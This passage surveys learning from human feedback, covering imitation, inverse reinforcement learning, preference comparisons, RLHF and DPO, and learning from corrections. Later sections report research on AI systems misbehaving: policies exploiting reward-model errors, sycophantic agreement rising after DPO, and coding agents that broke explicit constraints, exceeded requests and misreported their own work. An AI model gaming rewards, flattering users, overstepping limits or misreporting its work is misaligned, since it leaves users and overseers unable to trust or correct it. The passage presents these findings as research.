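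For unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues change the data instead. They add random noise to the expert's actions as the system carries them out, but record the actions the expert intended. The recordings show how the expert recovers from small errors. If a learner trains on a mixture of these and ordinary demonstrations, its error grows at most in proportion to the horizon. On simulated robots, this method did about as well as DAgger, with only one round of data collection and no need to run the learner. However, the experts were trained programs, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such noise may be undesirable in highly dexterous work.

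### How the main IRL algorithms work

Most inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithms start with a proposed reward function, then repeatedly work out how an agent with that function would behave, compare that behavior with the demonstrations, and adjust the function. The algorithms differ mainly in what they compare and what they output.

**Feature matching.** *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that an agent can perform nearly as well as the expert without knowing which of the reward functions that fit the demonstrations is correct. The paper assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known *features*. In the rug room, the features are the number of steps and the number of steps on the rug, with weights of −1 and −w. A policy's average return is then the weighted sum of its average feature totals, so a policy that matches the expert's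 average totals also matches the expert's average return, whatever the true weights are.

The algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy and repeats two steps. It first finds the weights under which the expert outscores every policy so far by the widest margin, then uses reinforcement learning to train a new policy for those weights. It stops when the margin is close to zero. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* compares this to a contest between a classifier that tries to tell the expert from the learner and a learner that tries to pass for the expert.

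The owner's totals are 6 steps and 0 rug steps. If the robot's first policy crosses the rug, its totals are 4 steps and 2 rug steps. With the penalty for each step fixed at 1, the owner's route scores higher for any w above 1, and the best policy is then to walk around the rug. That policy matches the owner's totals, so the algorithm stops. It outputs a policy, with the weights as a by-product, and Abbeel and Ng say that it may never recover the expert's actual reward function.

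**Maximum entropy IRL.** People don't always act the same way. If an owner walks around the rug on 9 trips out of 10, the trips average 5.8 steps, 0.2 of them on the rug. No single route matches those averages, but a random mixture of routes can, and in a larger room many mixtures would. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart and colleagues choose the most random mixture that matches the expert's averages. When actions have predictable results, the probability of each trajectory is then proportional to exp(return), which is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1.

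To fit w, the algorithm compares the predicted averages with the observed ones. At w = 3, the model predicts 0.04 rug steps per trip, but the owner averages 0.2, so w must be lower. The averages match at w = 2.1. The method produces one reward function and a probability for every trajectory, so it can be used to predict what people will do as well as to control robots. Ziebart and colleagues used it to learn route preferences from over 100,000 miles of driving by Pittsburgh taxi drivers. The method has trouble with very consistent experts. If the owner walked around the rug on all ten trips, raising w would always improve the fit, and w would grow without limit unless the designer added a penalty for large weights.

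Later versions apply the same idea to each action instead of to whole trajectories. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, writes the model in two equations, shown here without the discount factor:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′))

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + the average over next states s′ of log Σ exp(Q(s′, a′))

Q(s, a) is the action's Q-value, and each sum runs over the available actions a′. The logarithm in the second equation is a smoothed version of the highest Q-value in the next state, and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of actions.

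Kang proves that this model is the same as the economists' dynamic discrete choice model. IRL researchers explain the randomness as a preference for varied behaviour, while economists explain it as temporary influences on the person that the observer can't see. Both explanations predict the same probability for each choice, so no one can tell from a record of states and actions which is right.

**Bayesian IRL**, introduced by Ramachandran and Amir in 2007, outputs a posterior over reward functions, like the robot's 0.89 probability for w = 3 after one walk around the rug. It still works when the owner always walks around the rug, because the prior limits how far w can rise. Its main drawback is that each sample requires planning.

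**Adversarial methods.** In larger tasks, designers often don't know which features matter, so they let a neural network learn the reward function from raw states and actions. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, give the usual objective:

minimise over policies, maximise over reward functions: expert's return − learner's return

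The reward network is trained to distinguish the expert from the learner, and the learner then practises until the difference disappears. If the robot crosses the rug, the owner's reward minus the robot's is −2 under w = 0 and 4 under w = 3, so training the reward network selects w = 3, which gives the larger gap. If the robot walks around the rug, the gap is 0 under both values, and no reward function can distinguish the robot from the owner.

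The main output is a policy. The final reward network may be a poor guide to what the expert wanted, because it was trained to detect the remaining differences between the expert and one particular learner, and none remain once the learner matches the expert.

### What carries over to a new room

Suppose the owner moves the rug onto the recorded path, leaving the straight route bare. A robot that copies the recorded actions takes 6 steps, 2 of them on the rug. A robot that has inferred w = 3 and has a map of the new layout replans and goes straight across.

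| Room | Return from repeating the recorded path (w = 3) | Return from planning with w = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −6 | −6 |
| Rug moved onto the recorded path | −12 | −4 |

The recording shows which way the owner turned, but only the second robot has learned that the rug was the reason. Similarly, if the owner buys a robot with different wheels, the old motor commands may be useless to it, but it can still use w = 3.

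A cloned policy might learn to steer around rugs in general if the demonstrations came from hundreds of rooms and its input showed where each rug was. But it could still fail in a room where the best behaviour is different. In a longer room, for instance, the way around might take 12 steps while the short route still takes 4 steps, including 2 on the rug. With w = 3, crossing has a return of −10 and walking around has a return of −12, so the robot should now cross. Only a policy that had learned how the owner weighs distance against the rug would get this right.

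An inferred goal is reliable in a new situation only to the extent that the demonstrations determined it. An owner with w = 5 would also have walked around in the original room, but would want the robot to walk around in the longer room too. A robot that inferred w = 3 would make the wrong choice there, even though its estimate fit every demonstration.

IRL can also remove some of the expert's mistakes. If an owner with w = 3 absent-mindedly crosses the rug on 1 trip in 10, an exact clone does the same and averages a return of −6.4. A robot that infers w = 3 and plans for it always walks around and gets −6. This works only if the human model is correct to treat the crossings as mistakes. If the owner crosses on purpose when in a hurry, removing the crossings makes the robot worse.

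### What each route needs

| Method | What the expert does | Access to the environment | Main computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Gives demonstrations | None | One round of supervised training |
| DAgger | Gives demonstrations, then labels the learner's states | Runs of each new policy | Retraining after every round |
| Feature matching | Gives demonstrations | A model or simulator | Reinforcement learning for each new set of weights |
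| Maximum entropy IRL | Gives demonstrations | Usually a model or simulator | Planning for each adjustment of the reward |
| Bayesian IRL | Gives demonstrations | Usually a model | Planning for each sampled reward function |
| Adversarial methods | Gives demonstrations | Practice in a simulator or the real environment | Training a policy and a reward network together |

With this extra access, IRL may need fewer demonstrations. Li and colleagues compare cloning with their own adversarial method, which also learns a model of the environment. For experts who act partly at random, the number of demonstrations in the cloning bound grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate policies. In the bound for the adversarial method, it grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions. The agent only has to learn the reward from the demonstrations, because it learns how the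 environment works from its own practice.

There can be far fewer reward functions to choose from than policies. On a floor of 20 squares with 4 possible moves from each, there are 4²⁰ deterministic policies, or about a trillion, but the rug example has only 2 reward functions. The logarithm of the number of policies is 40 times the logarithm of the number of reward functions. The advantage of inferring the goal may be much smaller when the reward function is a neural network. It also depends on practice, which brings the drawbacks and risks of exploration.

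Without a model or practice, IRL loses much of its advantage over cloning in long tasks. The exponential lower bounds of Simchowitz and colleagues apply to any algorithm that uses only the recorded demonstrations, including IRL. They would apply even to a learner that knew the reward exactly. In the steering example, the learner could know that the robot should stay on the path but not which way to steer, because nobody had shown it how the robot responds when it drifts off.

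## Learning from comparisons between behaviours

Cloning and IRL both need someone who can perform the task, but a person comparing two behaviours only has to watch them and pick the better one. A model of those choices can then supply the reward for reinforcement learning.

### Judging what one cannot demonstrate

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used comparisons to teach behaviour that people can recognise but not perform. For example, they taught Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do a backflip without steering its leg through the movement or writing a formula to score backflips. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour.

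Even when people can give demonstrations, these may be misleading. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, point out that robot arms are hard to steer, and that people want autonomous cars to drive less aggressively than they drive themselves. Comparisons avoid both problems because people judge the robot's behaviour instead of demonstrating it, though they must still be able to see what matters in that behaviour.

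Scores can give more detail than comparisons, but Christiano and colleagues found that people scored behaviours less consistently than they compared them. In their simulated robot tasks, learning from comparisons also worked much better than learning from scores, even when the scores were exact. In Atari games, neither method was consistently better.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual human model for comparisons is the *Bradley–Terry* model, which dates from 1952:

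P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

R(A) and R(B) are the returns of the two behaviours. This is the Boltzmann formula with two options and β = 1. Only the difference between the returns matters, so adding 10 to both would not change the probabilities. In the rug room, the return for walking around is 2w − 2 higher than for crossing, so the probabilities are the same as for the owner's walk.

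To fit a reward model, training adjusts its parameters to make the recorded answers as probable as possible:

minimise −Σ log P(preferred behaviour over rejected behaviour)

Suppose the owner makes ten comparisons and prefers the trip around the rug in nine. The loss is smallest when the predicted probability is 0.9, which requires 2w − 2 = log 9, or w = 2.1. As in maximum entropy IRL, unanimous answers would push w up without limit, so Christiano and colleagues penalised large parameters. They also assumed raters answer at random 10% of the time. Every answer then has a predicted probability of at least 5%, so a single careless answer can shift the odds between two reward functions by a factor of at most 19.

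### Asking while the agent learns

A reinforcement learning agent may need thousands of hours of practice, far more than anyone could watch. Christiano and colleagues therefore had a reward model score the practice and asked people about a small sample of it. Their system runs three processes at the same time:

1. The policy acts, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to collect more of the predicted reward.
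2. The system shows a person pairs of clips from this practice, each one to two seconds long. The person picks the better clip, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
3. The reward model trains on all the answers so far and supplies updated rewards to the policy.

To measure the results, they used tasks that already had a reward function and hid it from the agent.

| Tasks | Human comparisons per task | Result |
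|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 | Close to reinforcement learning with the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 | Substantial learning on most games, and better than the true reward on some |

Each experiment took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time, and people judged less than 1% of the agent's behaviour. In the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on these judgements did better than one trained on the real score. An agent acting at random rarely overtakes a car, so it learns little from the real score, but the raters also rewarded it for getting close. In Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

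People need to keep comparing clips of the agent's behaviour throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected every comparison at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. This happened because the reward model had learned only part of the game from the early clips.

### Training language models on comparisons

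For language models, this method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). *Large Language Models* (2026) describes the pipeline that Ouyang and colleagues published in 2022. Developers first train the language model on example answers, which is a form of cloning. They then fit a reward model to people's comparisons of answers. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning uses the scores to update the language model.

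The last stage usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* gives the objective and its solution:

maximise: average reward − λ · KL(π, π₀)

best policy: π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / λ)

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's probabilities are from the old ones. If a robot starts by choosing each route half the time and its reward model has w = 3, training makes it walk around the rug 98% of the time with λ = 1 and 73% of the time with λ = 4.

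*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model. It solves the second formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = λ · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + a term that depends only on x

The last term cancels in a comparison between two answers to the same prompt, so developers can put this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and train the policy directly on the comparisons. If the owner prefers the trip around the rug in nine comparisons out of ten, a robot that starts out taking that trip 50% of the time will take it 90% of the time after training with λ = 1. Its policy implies a reward function with w = 2.1, although no separate model computed it.

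DPO takes less computation than RLHF because the language model does not have to write new answers during training. But the comparisons cover only answers that existed before training, much like the Pong agent's comparisons.

### How developers use comparisons now

Training on comparisons is now often one stage among several. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes how two families of open language models, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, are trained on example answers, then with DPO, then by reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify, such as whether a final answer is correct. *Limite 1B* (2026) reports on a much smaller model whose training also includes a round of DPO. However, *What Broke & Why* (2026) says that developers often skip preference training for reasoning and agent tasks with verifiable rewards.

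Many comparisons no longer come from people. For one Olmo 3 model, developers made 125,000 pairs using a rule of thumb about which answer would be better and another 125,000 using GPT-4.1 as the judge. *Olmo 3* (2025) explains that some pairs set an answer against a deliberately worse one, with the aim of making the model more capable rather than only matching human preferences. Such pairs are evidence of which answer is more competent, but only indirect evidence of what any user wants. They can also teach unintended behaviour. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate of sycophantic agreement, or siding with users to please them, more than doubled after DPO.

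In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a general reward model for robots on over a million trajectories without collecting new human comparisons. The model learned from estimates of progress in expert runs and from automatically generated pairs, such as a success and a failure, or a video and a partly rewound copy. In their tests on real robots, learning with Robometer led to success rates 2.4 to 4.5 times those of the best alternative.

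### How a policy exploits the reward model's errors

Standard practice keeps only the reward model that fits best, which discards the remaining uncertainty about the goal. Suppose the robot could also push the rug aside and walk straight across in 5 steps. A reward model that counts only total steps and steps on the rug would give this route a return of −5, better than the −6 for walking around. The owner may hate having the rug moved, but none of the comparisons included that option. The model could therefore predict every answer about the original two routes correctly and still lead the robot to move the rug.

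*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this effect using a "gold" reward model in place of people. As the policy moved further from its starting point, the learned reward kept rising, but the gold reward rose and then fell. DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that a curve of the same shape fits DPO and similar methods.

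The gains from collecting more comparisons grow slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000, using a 70-billion-parameter model in place of human raters. The largest achievable gain in true reward rose linearly with √log M, which increases by only 40% over that 500-fold range. Their theory also suggests optimising until the KL divergence from the starting policy reaches a level proportional to log M. They selected and reweighted existing answers, and have yet to test the result with human raters or full policy training.

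An average score can also hide the damage. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer as the reward. At the start, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of runs and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%.

| Reward used in training | Change in successes (percentage points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (percentage points) |
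|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| True task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer with corrected images | +14.1 | +1.9 |

Luo and colleagues then ran the trained policies on a physical robot. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training with Robometer, and to 10.0% after training with true completion. A developer who watched only the success rate would have seen an improvement in both cases. A second reward model, trained on progress scores rather than comparisons, had the same flaw.

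Checking Robometer's accuracy beforehand would not have revealed the problem either. It scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, because in most failures the robot achieved little and got a low score. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, it scored the success higher only 54% of the time. The formula for the best policy explains what followed, because it implies that training makes an outcome more common if it scores above the outcomes it can replace.

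Luo and colleagues used this rule to predict in which of three block-stacking layouts training would go wrong. In that layout, training raised the share of runs that stacked the wrong block from 20% to 69%. To fix this, they redrew the images with every object not named in the instruction back in its original place, so that moving the wrong drawer earned no reward. This method needs no human labels but does require a way to redraw the scene.

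### What ensembles and uncertainty estimates gain

An ensemble can make a policy more cautious where its reward models disagree. Suppose three models score pushing the rug aside at −5, −5 and −7, and all score walking around at −6. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* compares three ways of combining such scores:

| Rule | Score for pushing the rug aside | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Average | −5.67 | Push the rug |
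| Lowest score | −7 | Walk around |
| Average minus variance / 2λ, with λ = 1 | −6.33 | Walk around |

If all three models had scored it at −5, the robot would push the rug under every rule. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no calculation on the models' scores alone can detect an error they all share. They also give the error that remains after averaging J equally noisy models:

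variance of the average = variance of one model × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

ρ is the average correlation between the models' errors. With ρ = 0.5, five models still have 60% of the error variance of one, and no number of models could bring it below 50%.

Combining reward models has brought limited gains in practice. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles beat single reward models, especially if their members were pretrained separately, but that policies still exploited errors common to all members. Afrin and Shihab had reward models choose the best of 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems. Averaging five models raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points over single models, to 10%, and reduced how much the models overrated the answers they chose. More elaborate ways of combining the models did not clearly beat averaging,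 though the test was small and the model writing the answers was very weak.

A single reward model can also estimate its own uncertainty. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one to give a range for each score and adjusted the ranges on held-out data. On three datasets, the scores with the narrowest ranges were much more accurate. They propose giving less weight to uncertain scores during reinforcement learning, but leave a broader test of how this affects the trained policy to future work. They acknowledge that the ranges may become unreliable as the policy moves away from the data used to adjust them, which is also when the ranges are most needed.

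### How much each kind of evidence can tell

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* that a comparison between two behaviours gives at most 1 bit of information. With 4 possible moves at each of 20 steps, a demonstration picks one trajectory out of more than a trillion, and identifying that trajectory would take at least 40 yes-or-no answers. However, much of that detail may be irrelevant to the goal. In the rug room, which has only two routes and two values of w, a walk and a comparison each give 0.66 bits on average.

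With a comparison, the robot can ask about something the demonstrations left open. For example, a walk around the rug in the original room hardly helps the robot tell w = 3 from w = 5. The robot can instead ask the owner to choose between crossing the rug and going around it in the longer room, where the way around takes 12 steps. Crossing is better by 2 if w = 3 and worse by 2 if w = 5, so the answer shifts the odds between the two values by a factor of 7.4. The gain depends on choosing a useful pair of plans, since asking about the original room again would add almost nothing.

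### Demonstrations first, then comparisons

Palan and colleagues combined demonstrations and comparisons in a method called *DemPref*. It uses Bayes' rule to turn one or more demonstrations into a rough posterior over reward functions, which then serves as the prior for a series of comparisons. The robot in the rug room also learned in this order, first from the owner's walk and then from a comparison. Bıyık and colleagues later proved that, under their model, it is most efficient to collect demonstrations before comparisons.

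Palan and colleagues first tested DemPref with simulated people. They measured how closely the inferred reward weights matched the true ones, and counted the comparisons needed to reach the same accuracy with and without a demonstration.

| Task | Comparisons after one demonstration | Comparisons with no demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Driving on a highway | 10 | 30 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 10 | 35 |
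| Reaching with a robot arm | 10 | 20 |

Extra demonstrations did not always help. In the arm task, where good demonstrations were harder to produce, starting with three gave worse results than starting with one. Poor demonstrations can lead the robot to assign high probability to the wrong reward function, an error that must then be corrected through later comparisons.

Palan and colleagues had 15 people teach a real robot arm to reach a target while staying low and avoiding an obstacle. Each person used both DemPref, with one demonstration and 15 comparisons, and Bayesian IRL, with five demonstrations. The researchers had chosen these amounts so that the two methods would be about equally accurate with a simulated person. Significantly more participants judged that the DemPref robot did the task better (p = 0.02), and significantly more said they would rather use DemPref again.

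Many participants had struggled to steer the arm with a keyboard, and IRL learned only from those attempts. It often put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle, so some IRL robots did not reach for the target in tests where the obstacle was closer to the robot. Participants did not rate DemPref as easier to use, and several complained about waiting about 45 seconds while the robot computed each question.

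## Learning from corrections, interruptions and edits

In comparisons, people judge behaviour after it has finished. Corrections often come while the agent is still working, so it can use them both to fix what it is doing and as evidence about the goal.

### What a correction adds to a demonstration

Mehta and Losey store each correction as the robot's original trajectory paired with the part the person changed. A demonstration has no original trajectory to compare against. An edited draft has the same structure as a physical correction, because the agent can compare what it wrote with what the user kept.

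A correction doesn't have to show the best behaviour. Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, describe it as a noisy improvement, meaning that the changed trajectory is better than the robot's own but may still be far from ideal. In the rug room, an owner who can barely reach the robot might nudge it onto a path of 5 steps, 1 of them on the rug. This path has a return of −(5 + w). With β = 1 and even odds beforehand, the robot's conclusion depends on what it compares this path with:

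| How the robot reads the nudge | Likelihood if w = 0 | Likelihood if w = 3 | Posterior for w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a demonstration, chosen from all three paths | 0.245 | 0.117 | 0.32 |
| As a correction, chosen over the robot's own path | 0.269 | 0.881 | 0.77 |

As a demonstration, the nudge suggests that the owner doesn't mind the rug, since an owner with w = 3 would have gone all the way around. As a correction, it suggests that the owner does mind it, because the nudge reduced the robot's planned steps on the rug from two to one.

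Pressing stop gives the robot less detail. If the owner switches it off at the edge of the rug, the robot learns that carrying on looked worse to the owner than standing still, but not whether the problem was the rug, the speed or the noise. Corrections also come late, since the agent has to start doing the wrong thing before anyone can object. If the mistake would be serious, it may be better for the agent to ask first.

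### From a push to a changed reward

Robot arms usually treat a person's push as a disturbance. The most common controller makes the arm behave like a spring centred on its planned path, so it gives way to a push and returns when the person lets go. Someone who wants the arm to carry a mug lower has to keep holding the arm down until it reaches the table.

Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, treated the push as evidence about the reward function instead. Their robot repeats four steps throughout the task:

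1. It plans the best trajectory under its current reward weights and follows it, giving way if someone pushes.
2. It extends a push into a whole changed trajectory by smoothly bending the planned path.
3. It compares the features of the two trajectories and shifts its weights towards the changed one.
4. It plans again with the new weights and carries on with the same task.

The third step uses a short formula:

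new weights = old weights + α × (features of changed path − features of planned path)

The learning rate α sets how far one push moves the weights. In the rug room, the planned crossing has 2 rug steps and the changed path has none. The weight on rug steps is −w, so each push raises w by 2α. Suppose the robot starts at w = 0 with α = 0.3, and the weight on ordinary steps stays fixed at −1. The first push raises w to 0.6, and the robot still plans to cross. The second raises it to 1.2, which is above w = 1, where the two paths tie, so the robot goes around.

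The owner now has no reason to push again, and the estimate stays at 1.2 even if the true value is 3. That estimate is good enough for the original room, but in a room where the way around takes 8 steps, the robot would cross and the owner would have to correct it again.

Bajcsy and colleagues derived the formula from a Boltzmann-type human model, with approximations that make it fast enough for a moving arm. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) later used a small simulated task to test how much these approximations worsened the robot's performance. They measured *regret*, meaning how much worse the robot did than if it had known the goal. When the simulated person behaved as the model assumes, normalised regret was 0.62 with the fast method and 0.55 with a slower one that kept probabilities for the possible goals.

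Bajcsy and colleagues also had ten people correct a real robot arm as it carried a cup. The arm would tilt the cup, carry it too high or take it over a laptop. When the arm learned from pushes, people spent significantly less time and used significantly less force correcting it than with the spring-like controller, and it kept closer to the desired behaviour. Participants rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 out of 7, compared with 1.7 for the other controller, but they did not find it more predictable. One said that after a hard push it would sometimes "fall into another mode".

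The researchers had chosen the desired behaviour, shown it to the participants and given the robot the relevant features. The study is therefore good evidence that people can convey a known goal by pushing the robot, but it did not test whether a robot can discover preferences its designers did not anticipate.

### Keeping track of what a push leaves open

One push may change several things at once. Losey and O'Malley give the example of a person who pushes a robot arm carrying coffee away from a laptop. The new path also avoids a nearby table. The formula above lowers both weights, so the robot then avoids the table as if the person definitely wanted this, though the person may be happy for it to cross the table.

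They replaced α with a *Kalman filter*, a standard method for estimating hidden quantities from noisy measurements:

new weights = old weights + K × (features of changed path − features of planned path)

The robot recalculates the gain matrix K after each correction, based on how uncertain it is about each weight, how strongly the weights affect the best path and how noisy corrections are. The filter also keeps a covariance matrix of the remaining uncertainty, so the robot can be confident about the laptop but unsure about the table. It might start its next run near the table to invite a correction there, or avoid it if nobody will be watching.

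In simulations with 48 room layouts and no human participants, the filter learned the weights faster than the fixed-α formula. The filter assumes that people aim for the best path but make random errors. The simulated person broke this assumption by moving only one point of the path each time, so the result doesn't depend on the assumption being exactly right.

### One case or a general preference

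After a correction, an agent has to decide how much of its later behaviour to change. If it infers too little, the person has to repeat the correction, and if it infers too much, they have to undo changes they didn't intend.

Losey and colleagues compared two simulated robots carrying coffee over a laptop. One changed only its current path after each push, while the other also updated its reward weights. The second robot needed fewer corrections and less effort from the simulated person. It learned to avoid the laptop after four corrections. Updating the weights can also change behaviour in places nobody has corrected yet. In another of their examples, a push away from one obstacle makes the robot replan to avoid a second one further along.

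The same ability to generalise can spread a mistake. When the owner pushes the robot around the rug, the path has 2 fewer rug steps but 2 more total steps. If α is 0.6 and the robot can adjust both weights, the weight on steps rises from −1 to +0.2, as if the owner preferred longer paths. Robot arms have a similar problem, because a person who pushes a cup lower often tilts it as well.

Losey and colleagues addressed this by updating only the feature that the push changed most. They tested the method with a simulated person who accidentally pulled the cup closer while trying to lower it. This person had to correct the robot during 3.56 time steps on average, compared with 5.24 when the robot updated every feature. With 12 real people, the benefit depended on the task. When both the height and the angle of the cup were wrong, updating one feature at a time gave significantly more accurate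 weights. When only the height was wrong, the two methods did not differ significantly overall, and the robot that updated every feature learned the height better.

A person may also push the robot several times to make one intended change, so *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) has the robot reason about successive corrections together.

None of these methods helps if the person's reason is missing from the robot's list of features. An owner might push the robot off the rug because a cat is asleep there, but a robot whose only features are steps and rugs will infer that w is high. Tracking uncertainty doesn't solve this because, as Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) point out in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, it covers which of the robot's hypotheses might be correct, but not whether any of them is.

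Words can state the reason for a correction or its scope, though not every system can use that information. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) tested a very narrow kind of written correction on robot policies whose weights never changed. A language model turns a sentence such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds" into a brief downward adjustment, which the robot reuses on later attempts. After the researchers moved the base of a real arm, it kept missing its grasp. One sentence for each run of ten trials raised its successes with familiar objects from 10 out of 30 to 30 out of 30 in each of two conditions. Attempts to fold a shirt or stack boxes still failed every time.

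Kwon and colleagues had predicted those failures. In simulation, they found that the robot had the right target and plan but moved by the wrong amount in only 22 to 23% of the instructions it failed to carry out. In the other cases, it had misunderstood the instruction, picked the wrong object or abandoned the plan, and their adjustments could not express these errors.

Reusing a correction can also do harm. In a simulated task of putting a mug in a microwave, applying the same adjustment to all 50 runs fixed 5 of the 9 that had failed without it but broke 8 of the 41 that had succeeded, because the robot could not detect which runs needed it.

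### What developers correct in coding agents

People who write software with language-model agents often correct them, and some publish the logs. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 code repositories. They defined misalignment as a breakdown that becomes visible when the developer corrects the agent or objects. A language model extracted 16,118 such episodes and assigned each to one or more categories. Human reviewers checked a sample of 200 and judged 93% to be genuine.

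| What went wrong | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| The agent broke an explicit constraint | 38.3% |
| It misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| It misreported its own work | 22.6% |
| It wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
| It misdiagnosed the project | 11.6% |
| It did more than the developer asked for | 10.2% |
| It ran a malformed command or tool call | 2.9% |

Goal uncertainty is clearest in the second row. In 44% of those episodes, the developer had left an important gap in the request. One agent, for instance, implemented pagination as infinite scrolling when the developer wanted separate pages. But in the largest category, the developer had already stated the constraint. Better inference about unstated wishes would not have stopped one agent from turning a small database change into a full migration, because the developer had told it to keep the change narrow.

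Most episodes took extra effort from the developer and reduced their trust, but didn't damage the system. The logs show a resolution in only 9.3% of episodes. Of these resolutions, 91.5% came after the developer objected, 5.5% came when the developer took over, and 3.0% came when the agent corrected itself. These shares partly depend on how an episode is defined, because a mistake that the agent notices before anyone complains usually isn't counted.

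The logs also don't record corrections that developers make silently, by rejecting or editing the agent's code. These may be common, since an earlier study that Tang and colleagues cite found that only 44% of agent-written code survived into final commits.

Corrections in one session did not reliably prevent misalignment in the next. After a session with misalignment, the next session in the same repository also had some 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without any. This may be because agents forget corrections, or because some projects are harder than others. Misalignment became less frequent over the period studied, but broken constraints and inaccurate reports made up a growing share of it.

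### Remembering a correction and following it

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, tested whether agents would follow past corrections if they had access to them. From about two months of one developer's sessions, they took 19 tasks with 29 preferences to check, such as cleaning up temporary files. They removed the preferences from the task descriptions and gave six models different kinds of help:

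| What the agent received | Applicable preferences it met |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 31.6% |
| Past corrections retrieved by Mem0, a general memory system | 42.5% |
| The relevant rules in words | 54.0% |
| All the rules in words | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules with explicit conditions, plus checks during the task | 70.1% |

Even when shown every rule, agents broke almost half of the preferences. Some repeated a rule in their plans and then failed to apply it, and others prioritized finishing the task. Learning a user's preferences and following them are therefore separate problems, at least for these models. The test covers only one developer, so the exact percentages may differ for others.

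Zhou and colleagues' TellOnce system first determines how widely each correction applies. It discards instructions meant only for the current task and stores the others as rules for one project or for all tasks, along with any conditions and exceptions. If the meaning or scope is unclear, the rule stays inactive. Later feedback can revise or withdraw a rule.

Where possible, the system also writes a check for the rule. A separate language-model call must confirm that the check preserves the rule's meaning and agree with the check on examples that follow the rule, break it or fall outside it. In later tasks, a failed check can block an action or make the agent revise its work.

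Zhou and colleagues tested the whole system with three models on two sets of tasks. Simulated users corrected the agents during a learning phase, and the agents then did new tasks without corrections. The table gives the share of test questions on which an agent broke at least one applicable preference, as a range across the three models.

| Tasks | No memory | Best competing method | TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|
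| ClawArena | 98.8–100% | 73.6–88.1% | 34.7–68.8% |
| MemoryArena (travel planning) | 37.8–56.5% | 15.6–36.5% | 12.6–14.5% |

Task scores stayed about the same. On ClawArena, showing agents only the relevant rules instead of all of them reduced violations by 2 to 5 percentage points. Checking and revising reduced them by another 15 to 16 points, which was most of the improvement over a plain list of rules. The checks need extra computing, and Zhou and colleagues have not yet tested the system in long collaborations with people whose preferences keep changing.

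### Corrections that a robot should not simply copy

DAgger, which labels the states the learner visits with expert actions, works well if those actions are worth copying. But an operator who takes over a robot mid-task may be clumsy, and may be careful about only some parts of the movement.

Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, use the consistency of corrections to decide how closely to follow them. A general robot model, which they leave unchanged, proposes an action, and a small policy trained by reinforcement learning adjusts it. A separate model learns from past takeovers to predict how a person would correct the proposal and how much that correction would vary. The policy may depart from the predicted correction only within a limit on this quantity:

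deviation = average over action dimensions of (policy's action − predicted correction)² / σ²

σ is the predicted spread of the corrections in that dimension, such as the angle of one joint. When operators helped a robot plug in a phone charger, the spread was about three times as large for the least consistent joint as for the most consistent one. The same departure therefore counts about nine times as much on the consistent joint.

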